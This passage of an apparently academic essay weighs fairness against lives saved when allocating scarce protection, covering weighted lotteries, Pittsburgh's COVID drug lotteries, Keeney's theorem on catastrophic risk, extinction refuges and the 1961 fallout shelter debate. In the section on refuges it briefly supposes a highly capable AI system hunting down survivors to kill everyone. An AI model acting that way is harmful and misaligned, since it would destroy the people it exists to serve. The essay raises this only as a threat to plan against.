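which is always less than *n*, the size of the smaller group. With a million people on one side and one on the other, the coin toss costs nearly 500,000 lives on average and the weighted draw costs less than one. The weighted draw never costs more than about 17% of the larger group. The two-district example is close to this maximum, because it costs 100 lives out of 600.

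But with a million people on one side, the weighted draw loses few lives in expectation only because it gives the lone person almost no chance. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough to justify a result to those who lose, and that they are also owed a true statement that it could easily have gone the other way. A planner could say this to people in South after a draw with 25% odds, but it would be absurd to say it to someone who had one chance in a million.

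### Whether larger groups should get better odds

Jens Timmermann reaches the 75% draw without adding people up. His *individualist lottery* gives each of the 800 people an equal chance of being drawn. The rescuer must save the winner, and then everyone who can be saved along with the winner. People in North survive if any of 600 names is drawn, so they have a 75% chance. *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* (Adams 2020) discusses this proposal together with the work of Ben Saunders, who defends weighted lotteries as reflecting both fairness and the good of saving more people. Weighted lotteries also avoid Kamm and Scanlon's complaint against Taurek's coin toss, since every additional person changes the odds.

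Scanlon nevertheless rejects weighted lotteries. He argues that deciding by numbers already gives everyone their due, so a lottery would only redistribute luck. Saunders replies that this argument depends on background assumptions and gives no general reason to reject such lotteries. The argument would be stronger if luck had already determined who belongs to which group.

Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, defends something close to that assumption. Three castaways are on one island and two on another. The rescuer knows nothing else about them, so from the rescuer's perspective each had a 3-in-5 chance of ending up on the island with three. Walden argues that this is as much a lottery as drawing ping-pong balls, because physics determines a ball's path just as much as a castaway's. If a fair lottery has already taken place, the rescuer can simply save the three.

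By the same reasoning, someone who didn't know which district they lived in would have a 75% chance of survival under the North-only plan, compared with 62.5% under the weighted draw and 50% under the coin toss. But Walden stipulates that the rescuer knows nothing relevant about the castaways. He says the choice would be very different if the people on the smaller island had long been neglected because there were so few of them. South may be in that position too, if neglect explains its old software. Its residents' disadvantage didn't come from bad luck on the day of the attack, so Walden's argument doesn't show that they have already had their chance.

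Another objection to weighted lotteries is that they give people with equal claims unequal chances. A defender can reply that everyone has the same 1-in-800 chance of being drawn, and that people in North benefit from having more neighbours. But people in South are only a third as likely to survive as people in North, and survival is what matters to them. Broome seems right that only the coin toss is fair when claims are equal. North gets extra weight because more lives would be saved there, so a weighted lottery is a compromise between saving lives and fairness.

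Iwao Hirose raises the problem of an inverse lottery, which gives the larger group the worse odds. Walden makes a similar objection to Timmermann. Instead of drawing the name of someone to save, the rescuer could draw the name of someone to abandon, and abandon everyone else in that person's group too. Each name would still have a 1-in-800 chance of being drawn, but North would survive only 25% of the time, and the average number saved would fall to 300. Equal chances of being drawn therefore can't fully justify weighted lotteries. Saunders also appeals to the Pareto principle, that we should make some people better off when nobody else becomes worse off. This supports the original lottery over the inverse one, because saving the winner's neighbours helps them without making anyone worse off, while abandoning the loser's neighbours only harms them.

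The odds are harder to set when groups overlap, for example when one repair would protect a hospital and half a town, and another would protect the same hospital and a school. Gerard Vong designed a weighted lottery for such cases and criticised Timmermann's. *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* argues that Vong's lottery fails both the standard of fairness he most explicitly endorses and the one he seems to hold against Timmermann. Repairs to shared infrastructure would very often protect overlapping groups, so a planner would have to choose the odds without an agreed theory of how to set them.

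### Lots in a lifeboat and in Pittsburgh's hospitals

An American court recommended drawing lots in *United States v. Holmes* (1842). The ship *William Brown* had hit an iceberg the year before, and the crew of an overloaded, leaking longboat threw more than a dozen passengers overboard to keep the boat afloat. A jury convicted one of the sailors, Alexander Holmes, of manslaughter. Justice Henry Baldwin had told the jury that sailors who were not needed to handle the boat had to give way to passengers, and that people in an equal position should draw lots. He allowed an exception when danger came too suddenly for a draw, but not when people had seen it coming and had time to draw lots.

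The case was about killing some people to save others, which most of us judge more harshly than failing to rescue people, so it doesn't settle what an agency with too few repair crews should do. Baldwin also wanted to leave some sailors out of the draw because the boat needed them.

Lotteries are rare in medicine. *Lottery or Triage?* mentions that Oregon once used one to allocate places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. It also describes a widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that recommended choosing randomly among patients with similar prognoses during the COVID-19 pandemic, instead of first come, first served.

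Pennsylvania had a lottery for the antiviral remdesivir in the spring of 2020, when there was too little of it for COVID patients. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) sets out the procedure. Staff first divide the number of available courses by the number of eligible patients they expect, so 25 courses for 100 patients gives a baseline chance of 25%. They then adjust the chance for each patient. A patient from a poor neighbourhood gets 1.25 times the baseline, or about 31%, and so does an essential worker such as a nurse or bus driver. Someone who is both gets 1.5 times the baseline. A patient who is likely to die within a year from another condition gets half the baseline. Staff then draw a random number from 1 to 100, and a patient with a 31% chance is offered the drug if the number is 31 or lower.

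A separate team, not the treating doctors, runs the draw without seeing patients' names, ages, race or disabilities, and two people witness it. Patients can appeal if the team got a fact about them wrong, but not because they object to the rules.

*A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* (White, McCreary, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes how 21 hospitals used the lottery. During 24 days of shortage, the hospitals had 55 courses of remdesivir for 93 eligible patients. They halved the chances of patients on ventilators or similar life support after evidence emerged that the drug helped those patients less.

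| Group | Adjustment | Average chance without weights | Average chance with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor neighbourhood | up 25% | 48% | 57% |
| Essential worker | up 25% | 47% | 60% |
| Likely to die within a year | down 50% | 42% | 26% |
| On a ventilator or similar support | down 50% | 70% | 57% |

The averages don't match the adjustments exactly, partly because some patients belonged to more than one group and partly because the rule about ventilators came later. The team ran the draw as planned every day it was needed. All 55 courses went to patients, and the drug ran out for the last three days of the shortage. Black and white patients received the drug at nearly the same rate, 61% and 59%. White and colleagues point out that equal access may not be enough when the disease has hit Black communities harder.

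This shows that hospitals can run a weighted lottery under pressure. It is much weaker evidence about how much fairness reduces the number of lives saved, because the study reports who got the drug but not how many patients survived. With only 93 patients, the study also did not find a statistically significant effect of the weights on who actually received treatment.

The weights combine different kinds of reasons. The University of Pittsburgh policy favours essential workers mainly because they can save others and keep services running. Like the need to keep enough sailors in the lifeboat, that is a general reason to treat them and doesn't give them a stronger claim. The policy adds that society may owe them treatment because they took risks for everyone else, which does sound like a claim. The policy explains why these groups should get better odds, but not why the increase should be 25%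 instead of 10% or 50%.

Two of Broome's critics, Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, argue that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate, and that a lottery with the wrong ones is unfair. Piller replies that claims are sometimes easy to measure, for example when one person did nine hours of a shared job and another did one. Where only a rough range makes sense, an official could pick a number within it at random. But a public body would probably do better to choose a round number openly and let people argue about it before the emergency.

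A second lottery in the same hospital system ran into serious problems after the draw. In December 2021 the system was due to receive 450 doses of an antibody treatment that protected people whose immune systems responded poorly to vaccines. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*, report that staff entered the 10,834 people at highest risk and gave those from the poorest neighbourhoods two entries each. Residents of these neighbourhoods won 29.1% of the doses, compared with 16.6% in simulated draws without the extra entries.

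Only 125 of the 450 winners received the treatment. Another 181 declined it, 86 didn't respond to repeated calls, and 46 were ineligible, for example because they had caught COVID. Among white winners 29.4% received it, compared with three of the 41 Black winners (7.3%). McCreary and colleagues found that staff were less likely to reach Black winners by telephone, and that those they reached were less likely to accept. The draw gave people a fair chance of being offered the treatment, but telephone contact, costs and distrust then affected who received it, even though the system had arranged transport and placed clinics near poor neighbourhoods. A planner who guarantees a district a 25% chance of protection therefore has to count the people who are actually protected.

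### What a draw needs in an emergency

The Pittsburgh hospitals had a list of eligible patients, enough time and a draw that people could check. They compiled the list from electronic records instead of waiting for doctors to refer patients. A committee designed the antibody lottery in two weeks, with state guidance on fair allocation already in place. McCreary and colleagues doubt that this would have been possible without earlier planning and the support of the system's leaders. A cyberattack could take away many of these advantages. If attackers lock the hospitals' records, nobody can produce the list, and people may not trust a random number from a website while hackers are breaking into other websites. An agency could prepare by keeping recent lists offline and planning to draw numbered balls in public.

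Officials also have to decide who may enter a lottery and what they owe to those who lose. Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025), in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs*, identify these as the main practical issues for lotteries to choose which rare-disease drugs to fund. During Black October, a draw between a hospital and a cryptocurrency company would have treated very unequal claims as equal. A draw among hospitals of similar size would have made more sense. Victims called at different times, but security firms could have held a draw among each day's callers, much as the Pittsburgh team did for new patients. The firms would still have had to break or renegotiate some retainers, unless they used only staff not needed by their contract clients.

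New claimants may also appear after the draw. Adams imagines a rescuer who sees one person on a rock and two on another, and holds a weighted draw that the first rock wins. The rescuer then notices a third person on the second rock and draws again, and the second rock wins. He then notices one more person on each rock, making two and four. The ratio is again one to two, so the first draw had the correct odds, and if correct draws are binding he must turn back to the first rock. It seems wrong that adding one person to each side should reverse his duty, and Adams concludes that weighted lotteries fail to respect people equally.

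The rescuer can avoid this by drawing again whenever he finds someone new, as Timmermann's lottery requires. In a large emergency, however, officials who can keep redrawing could stop when they like the result. It would be safer to publish a closing time and hold a new draw for each later delivery of supplies. The Pittsburgh remdesivir team guarded against repeated draws by entering each patient only once.

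A lottery would probably be most practical in an AI-assisted pandemic, because drugs and vaccines arrive in batches over weeks, many people have similar claims, and health services already keep lists of patients. A cyberattack that shuts down power and water across a region for days could leave enough time to draw lots for the order in which crews visit similar towns. If an attack will kill people within hours, there is no time to gather claimants and witnesses, and crews should go wherever they can save the most people.

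Even then, Baldwin's point about foreseeable danger applies. An agency that expects attacks on hospitals or waterworks could draw lots for the order of repairs months in advance and adjust the order for the number of people in danger. Attackers could use a published order to see which towns would wait longest for help, so the agency would have to keep it secret. It could hold the draw in front of independent witnesses and leave a sealed copy of the results with a court, so that towns at the end of the list could later check that nobody had moved them there.

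## Equal risk, mass death and refuges for a few

When a planner draws lots for the order of repairs, the towns get equal chances, and some will be repaired in time whatever the order. With other ways of equalising chances, everyone might live or everyone might die. A planner may therefore have to accept less equal risks to make mass death less likely, or a higher chance of mass death to make risks more equal. The worst case is human extinction, which a refuge for a few thousand people might prevent while leaving everyone else to die.

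### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a famous argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most total well-being. He assumed that individuals and the social planner all follow expected utility theory, ranking risky options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. He also assumed that the planner shares any preference that everyone holds. From these assumptions he proved that the planner must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual utilities, so how evenly people share the total doesn't matter.

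Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates his objection with two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equal claims to one donated kidney. The planner can give the kidney to Ann or toss a coin for it.

| Option | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for it | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
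| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

Suppose it would be just as good for Bob to get the kidney as for Ann. Then giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it are equally good if the coin lands heads, and equally good if it lands tails. Expected utility theory implies *state dominance*, the principle that two options are equally good overall if they are equally good in every possible state. So Harsanyi's planner has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

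Neither option is fairer ex post, since either way one patient gets a kidney and the other doesn't. The toss is much fairer ex ante, because it gives each patient a 50% chance instead of giving one 100% and the other nothing.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) quotes this reply along with Amartya Sen's answer that a higher standard need not include Harsanyi's axiom. The paper adds that Harsanyi's assumptions forbid society to be more averse to risk than its members are. That restriction would be awkward for anyone planning for catastrophes, where extra caution seems most reasonable.

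Broome resolves the conflict by counting fairness as part of the outcome. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" is then a different and better outcome than "Ann simply gets the kidney", and the coin toss no longer conflicts with state dominance. Bradley and Stefánsson think there is some truth in this, but that someone still has to show how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. They prefer to treat chances as goods in their own right. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much as a kidney, two such chances are worth more than one certain kidney, and even a planner who only adds up what people have will toss the coin. *Against Fair Chances*, by Eyal, denies that fairness applies directly to chances.

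There is also a puzzle about what to do after the toss. If the coin lands heads, the planner can give Ann the kidney or toss again, which would give Bob another equal chance. A planner who looks only at the chances still to come would never stop tossing. The obvious answer, that Bob has already had his chance, seems right, but it means that the fairness of an option depends on what happened earlier as well as on what may happen next. More generally, Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* explains that, because of Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who wants to favour equality has to give up either part of Harsanyi's standard of rationality or the rule that the planner follows unanimous preferences.

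### Keeney's theorem with two people

Equal chances have another drawback, unrelated to Harsanyi. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson imagines that Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village that would have great difficulty attracting new ones. Under one policy, Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe. Under another, each faces an independent 50% risk of death.

On average one person dies under either policy, and the equal risks are clearly fairer ex ante. But if the risks are independent, equal risks give the village a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of losing both doctors, which could not happen when Ann bore all the risk. There is also a 25% chance that neither doctor dies and a 50% chance that exactly one does.

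The general result uses the variance of the number of deaths, a measure of how far that number tends to stray from its average. Count a death as 1 and a survival as 0. If someone dies with probability *p*, the variance for that person is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when their fate is certain and highest when *p* is one half. For independent risks the variances add up:

variance of deaths = sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over everyone at risk.

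Now move an amount of risk *d* from a person with a higher risk *p*₁ to a person with a lower risk *p*₂, without making the second person the worse off of the two. The expected number of deaths stays the same, and the variance rises by

2*d*(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − *d*),

which is always positive. For Ann and Bob, *p*₁ is 1, *p*₂ is 0 and *d* is one half, so the variance rises from 0 to one half. Making everyone's risk the same raises the variance as high as it can go for that expected number of deaths, as long as the risks are independent.

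Ralph Keeney, who studied decisions about public risks, proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that the two aims conflict. A planner who ranks policies only by the number of deaths, and who prefers more equal risks, must be "risk prone" about that number, which means preferring a gamble between few deaths and many to the certainty of a number in between. This is the opposite of catastrophe aversion, the wish to avoid very many deaths at once.

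But a planner need not judge policies only by the number of deaths. A planner could dislike large death tolls and separately dislike putting all the risk on Ann. These two concerns are consistent, though they would sometimes conflict and leave the planner with a hard choice.

The conflict also becomes very small in a large population. If a million people each face an independent 50% risk, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the number of deaths is 500. About half a million people die, and the total very rarely differs from that by more than 1,500. The planner could remove this uncertainty by choosing half a million victims in advance, but hardly anyone would think it worth doing. Equal risks pose a realistic threat of extinction only if people's fates are linked.

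### What happens when people share a danger

Keeney's theorem depends on the risks being independent. Suppose the planner tosses one coin to decide which doctor dies. Each still faces a 50% risk, but they cannot both die. If both doctors instead travel in a vehicle with a 50% chance of a crash that kills them both, each again faces a 50% risk, but the chance of losing both is twice as high as with independent risks.

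| Policy | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is certain to die | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A coin picks one victim | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent risks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Shared vehicle | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends the theorem to linked risks, using a stricter standard than variance. One distribution of deaths is more catastrophic than another if both have the same average number of deaths and every planner who thinks each further death is at least as bad as the last would rate the first no better. The paper shows that, for two people, equalising risk makes the distribution more catastrophic if the correlation between their fates stays the same or rises, and less catastrophic if the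 correlation falls far enough.

Suppose one person has a 1/2 risk of dying and another has an independent 1/4 risk, so the chance that both die is 1/8. The planner then evens out the risks at 3/8 each. Depending on how the two risks are linked, the chance that both die could fall to zero, stay at 1/8, or rise to 3/8, in which case the two people always live or die together. For larger populations, Bernard and colleagues found no general answer. If a policy also changes how everyone else's risks are linked, the total number of deaths can become more or less variable.

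In one of their examples, a better navigation system might make the risk of a crash more equal between good and bad drivers, but a bug could then cause accidents in all the cars on the same day. The same reasoning seems to apply to protective AI. If every hospital relied on one model to find and repair flaws in its software, patients everywhere would be about equally safe, but an attacker who got around that model could reach all the hospitals at once. Using several different models would make this less likely, though some hospitals would end up with a worse one. A planner could restore equal chances beforehand by assigning the models to hospitals by lottery.

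Sharing a danger isn't always worse than facing it separately. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, contrast two cases about air travel. The American president and vice president fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which has an unknown defect, and thought they should fly together. Each has the same chance of survival either way, but flying together makes it very unlikely that some will be left to mourn the others.

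### Whether people are averse to catastrophe

Two years after Keeney's paper, Hammerton and colleagues published a survey, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982). They asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with an independent risk to each member. In the version that Rheinberger and Treich describe, the group had 100 people and each independent risk was 1%. Under the independent risks, two or more people would die about 26% of the time. Of the 118 respondents, 100 preferred the certain loss of one life, which looks like strong catastrophe aversion.

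The survey's wording weakens this evidence. Nobody knew who the victim would be, so respondents could think of the certain death as a draw in which everyone had a 1% chance of being picked. On that reading, both options were equally fair ex ante, and respondents could choose the smaller spread of deaths without giving up equal chances. To find out which of these two aims people put first, a survey would have to name the victim.

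In a later study, Keller and Sarin asked a similar question and found the opposite, with 42 of 53 people preferring the independent risks. They also asked about 100 islanders threatened by a fatal disease, with too little serum to protect them fully. A health officer could give everyone a low dose, leaving each with a 10% risk, or give a double dose to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 respondents chose the equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal doses make the number of deaths vary more. But the variance is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones, a difference so small that the answers are strong evidence about attitudes to fairness but almost none about attitudes to mass death.

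Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it in the studies they reviewed. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) likewise reports that the public doesn't support placing a higher value on lives lost in catastrophes. But the wording of a question has a large effect on people's answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 72% of people preferred saving 200 out of 600 for certain when the question was about lives saved, but 78% preferred a gamble when the same choice was about deaths. Most of the studies also involved fewer than 1,000 possible deaths, so they are a poor guide to what people would want if billions were at risk.

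A better argument for catastrophe aversion is that large losses of life also harm the survivors. The village without a doctor is a small example. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certain loss of 200 people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he thinks the deaths of 200 million Americans, two thirds of the population, would harm society more than a million times as much as the deaths of 200. This is plausible, since hospitals, farms and governments would collapse and many more people would die. But extinction leaves no survivors to suffer these effects, so anyone who thinks it is especially bad needs another reason.

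### Three policies for eight billion people

Suppose a catastrophe will kill all 8 billion people on Earth unless a protective measure works, and three measures are possible. An all-or-nothing defence has a 1% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. A reserved shelter saves 80 million people whom officials have chosen in advance. An open shelter also saves 80 million, but officials choose them by lot from the whole population.

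| Measure | Each person's chance of survival | Expected survivors | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing defence | 1% | 80 million | 99% |
| Reserved shelter | 100% for 80 million people, 0% for the rest | 80 million | 0% |
| Open shelter | 1% | 80 million | 0% |

All three have the same aggregate survival, so a planner who cares only about that would be indifferent between them. Only the all-or-nothing defence risks extinction, and only the reserved shelter gives people unequal chances.

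In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) compares small versions of these policies, with three people and three equally likely outcomes, and lists four concerns that could make a planner prefer one to another. The desire to avoid a catastrophe counts against the all-or-nothing defence, and the desire to give people equal chances counts against the reserved shelter. Concern for equal outcomes counts against both shelters, because some people live while others die. Concern for sparing individuals uncertainty favours the reserved shelter, because everyone knows their fate in advance.

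The wish to spare people uncertainty seems a terrible reason to prefer the reserved shelter, since 99% of people would be certain to die. Bovens says of a similar choice in food safety that this view may strike us as "so inhumane that it is outright ludicrous", though he adds that it can make sense elsewhere, such as in choosing between a reliable admissions test and one that leaves much to luck. The wish for equal outcomes isn't much more attractive here, since the all-or-nothing defence satisfies it perfectly but everyone dies 99 times in 100.

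That leaves the open shelter, which gives everyone an equal chance and still prevents extinction. So fairness and humanity's survival need not conflict when anyone can be given a place in the shelter and there is time to hold a lottery. They conflict when the only alternative to an all-or-nothing defence is a shelter for a fixed group, such as the residents of one island.

The three measures would not save exactly the same number of people on average, and nobody would know the odds. Stefánsson points out that Keeney's definition of catastrophic risk needs precise probabilities, which we don't have for the risks from artificial intelligence. If the all-or-nothing defence had a 2% chance of working, it would save 160 million people on average, twice as many as either shelter. A planner would then have to decide whether to give up 80 million expected lives to avoid a 98% chance of extinction.

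### Parfit's comparison and the case for refuges

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would say that the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If 1% of people survived, they could eventually rebuild, and nearly all of human history might still lie ahead, but extinction would prevent this.

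On this view, both shelters are far better than the all-or-nothing defence, even though all three save the same number of people on average. With a shelter, humanity almost certainly has a future if the survivors can recover, while the all-or-nothing defence gives it only a 1% chance of a future.

Several researchers have proposed refuges for this purpose. Robin Hanson, in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008), considered refuges with as few as about 100 people, who might have to start again by hunting and gathering. Karim Jebari (2015) proposed underground refuges that are isolated and self-sufficient, and that are always occupied because some disasters would leave no time to get inside. Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra (2015) compared refuges underground, under water and in space. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) ranked island nations as refuges from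 an extreme pandemic, with Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top.

Such refuges would do very little for people alive today. Suppose a refuge holds 10,000 people and works half the time, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside. On average, the refuge would save five people now living. If the same money could protect a city of a million people from a separate 1-in-1,000 risk of death, it would save 1,000 on average, so the refuge is a very poor choice by the standard of aggregate survival.

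The result is different if future people count. The refuge reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 2,000. If 100 billion people would live after a recovery, this adds 50 million future lives on average. These figures are invented, but almost any realistic ones would give the same pattern, so the case for a refuge depends on whether we should count people who don't exist yet.

Taurek's question "Worse for whom?" is harder to answer here than in the case of the five patients. Each of those patients would have lost their life, but people who never come to exist lose nothing. One reply is that the world can be worse without being worse for anyone. Another is that extinction would be bad for people now alive. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do would seem pointless if we knew that nobody would live after us. His argument may justify spending something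 on refuges, but it gives a weaker reason than Parfit's because it counts only the interests of people now living.

### Who would get a place

The people in a refuge would be there because humanity needs some survivors, much as the lifeboat in the *Holmes* case needed some sailors. This need can justify choosing a few doctors, farmers and engineers, and perhaps favouring people young enough to have children, but it can't justify selling the remaining places or giving them to officials' relatives.

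A planner could reserve the places that need special skills and draw lots for the rest. If a refuge for 1,000 people needed 200 specialists, a worldwide draw for the other 800 places would give each person about a 1-in-10-million chance, which is far too small to comfort the losers much. The draw would mainly help by preventing wealth and connections from deciding who gets in.

The selection would be easier to defend if living in the refuge were a burden. Jebari's refuge has to be occupied all the time, so its residents would spend months or years underground for a disaster that will probably never come. If volunteers took turns, the survivors would be whoever happened to be on duty. Many people could then have some chance of a place without anyone buying one.

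Islands are harder to share. Boyd and Wilson rank them on features such as location and resources, and the people protected would be those who already live there. If an island's government admitted foreigners by lottery during a pandemic, they might bring the disease with them. It could admit some people years earlier, but probably few voters would support this for the sake of fairness to strangers.

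### Whether an escape makes people reckless

A refuge could also increase the danger to everyone outside it. Suppose the head of an AI company is deciding whether to release a system that has a 10% chance of killing everyone who has no refuge. If the company has a bunker that works half the time, the head's risk of death falls to 5% while the public's stays at 10%. The benefits of a successful release don't change, so the release looks more attractive to the head.

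Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, and that entry would be optional. According to Hao, he expected governments to want the technology badly and thought its key scientists would need protection. This doesn't show that he or anyone else took more risks because of a possible bunker, and living in one after the end of civilisation would be grim. Denying refuge places to anyone who decides whether to release dangerous systems would still be a sensible precaution, because it would remove their private advantage and exclude few people with useful skills.

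### Which AI catastrophes a refuge could survive

Refuges seem most useful against an engineered pandemic. An already isolated group could wait for the disease to die out if it had enough food and nobody brought the infection in. A refuge that people enter only after a warning would be much less reliable, because someone could arrive infected but without symptoms.

Refuges would help less against cyberattacks on power, water and food supplies. Such attacks could kill huge numbers of people, but some farming communities and isolated groups would very probably survive without help. Nick Beckstead made a similar point about global catastrophes in general in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). He noted that government bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection, and found few situations in which a purpose-built refuge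 would make the difference between recovery and extinction.

A refuge would probably be close to useless against a highly capable AI system that was trying to kill everyone. Unlike a virus, such a system could search construction records, follow supplies or wait for the residents to come out. Even if it never found them, they could not rebuild while it controlled the surface. Many safety researchers worry about this AI catastrophe more than any other, so a plan that relied on refuges would leave out the main danger it was meant to address.

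### The fallout shelter dispute of 1961

Americans argued about most of these questions in 1961. On 25 July, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked Congress for money to find and stock fallout shelters in existing buildings, and promised to tell citizens how to protect their families. Many people took this as advice to build a shelter at home. Such advice favoured families with a house, a garden or basement, and money to spare, and left out most people in city apartments.

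In August, *Time* magazine's article "Gun Thy Neighbor?" quoted a man near Chicago who planned to mount a machine gun at the hatch of his shelter. In September, the Jesuit priest L. C. McHugh defended the use of force in *Ethics at the Shelter Doorway*, published in the magazine *America*. He argued that people who try to break into a full shelter are attacking the family inside, and that the family may repel them by any effective means. Owners could choose to sacrifice themselves for their neighbours, but he didn't think morality required it.

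Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, condemned the policy of every family for itself as immoral and unjust. He was partly answering a different question from McHugh, who asked what a family may do once the bombs are falling and its shelter is full. Dun objected to a way of preparing that would put families in that position. McHugh could be right that a family may then turn others away, even if the government was wrong to let protection depend on who owned a basement. His argument applies only when the shelter is full, so it doesn't justify turning anyone away while there is still room.

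The dispute spread from families to whole districts. Civil defence officials in Nevada and inland California talked about using armed men or pistols to keep out refugees from Los Angeles. Residents of their towns lived farther from the likely targets but had no better claim to safety than the refugees. Island refuges could face the same conflict on a much larger scale.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of Kennedy's own advisers, read a draft of the government's shelter pamphlet and complained to the president that it would save the better-off and abandon the people who had voted for him. He especially scorned a picture of a family escaping to sea in a cabin cruiser. The administration revised the pamphlet and put more emphasis on community shelters.

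Critics also argued that shelters would make war more likely. In November nearly 200 Boston-area academics warned Kennedy in an open letter that people who believed they could survive a nuclear war would be more willing to risk one. Supporters such as the strategist Herman Kahn thought civil defence would make American threats more credible to the Soviet Union. Both sides assumed that protection at home would affect the risks leaders would take, but they disagreed about whether this was desirable. Nobody could measure the effect, and the government built too few shelters to test it.

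Home shelters never became common. By one frequently repeated estimate, Americans had built about 200,000 by the mid-1960s, enough for fewer than one household in 200. Besides the moral argument, cost, doubts about whether shelters would work and the end of the Berlin crisis probably all played a part. Because no attack came, the episode is evidence of what people found acceptable to say and plan, but not of how they would have treated people who came to their shelters.

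The move to community shelters was a sensible answer to the complaint about home shelters, but it would be harder to copy for a refuge against extinction. A public basement with room for 200 people can usually take another 50 if everyone accepts less space. A sealed refuge with ten years of food for 1,000 people would run short if it admitted more, and during a pandemic one late arrival might kill everyone inside. Its planners would have to decide who gets a place, and explain the choice to everyone else, before sealing it.

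## How strict a fairness constraint can be

A government could avoid deciding who gets into a refuge by building one only if it has room for everybody. This is the strictest fairness constraint a government could adopt, and in practice it would mean building no refuges. Milder constraints accept some inequality and save more people. The table compares five of them in the two-district example, where 600 units can protect everyone in North, everyone in South, or some people in each.

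| Rule | Chance in North | Chance in South | Saved | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for everyone or no one | 0% | 0% | 0 | 600 |
| Equal chances | 50% | 50% | 400 | 200 |
| Floor of 25% | 75% | 25% | 500 | 100 |
| Weight on inequality (*k* = 200) | 75% | 25% | 500 | 100 |
| Equal chances unless they cost 150 lives or more | 100% | 0% | 600 | 0 |

Each of the last three rules depends on a number the planner has to choose, and much of the argument is about whether anyone could justify one number over another.

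### Protection for everyone or for no one

Protecting all 800 people would take 1,200 units, and the planner has 600. Under this rule, the planner leaves the units in the warehouse, and 600 people die who could have been saved. The planner would also have to leave the units unused if there were 1,199 of them.

The best argument for the rule is that it encourages people to prepare before the emergency. If legislators know that their own families will get nothing unless South is covered too, they have a strong reason to pay for the missing 600 units, and nobody can use wealth or connections to escape the danger alone. But this threat is useful only until the attack begins. After that, withholding the units can't persuade anyone to buy more, so a planner who carries out the threat lets 600 people die without any benefit. And if legislators expect the planner to relent, they have little reason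 to take the threat seriously.

The rule also works badly for protective AI. A planner who insisted on access for everyone or no one would have to either give a model that finds security flaws to attackers as well as defenders, or withhold it from everyone, including hospitals. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which discusses giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, notes that the security community has long valued openness and may dislike such schemes. It advises companies to be transparent about how they decide who gets access.

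Engineers trying to make a model treat groups equally sometimes make people worse off without meaning to. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a model that picks out high-risk patients for follow-up care and misses a larger share of the Black patients than of the white ones. Engineers can adjust the model to find more of the Black patients, as long as accuracy doesn't fall too far. If a gap remains, they can close it by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low risk, but those patients then lose their follow-up care and no Black patient benefits.

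Common fairness measures require two groups' rates to match but don't specify the level, and the easiest way to match them is usually to raise one and lower the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this when they ran two popular fairness toolkits on standard data about incomes and credit. One group did gain in these tests, so they aren't pure cases of levelling down. But engineers usually report only the gap between the groups, so readers can't tell whether the other group's loss was necessary. A planner should therefore publish each district's chance of survival and not just the gap between districts, which is zero whether everyone has a 50% chance or everyone is certain to die.

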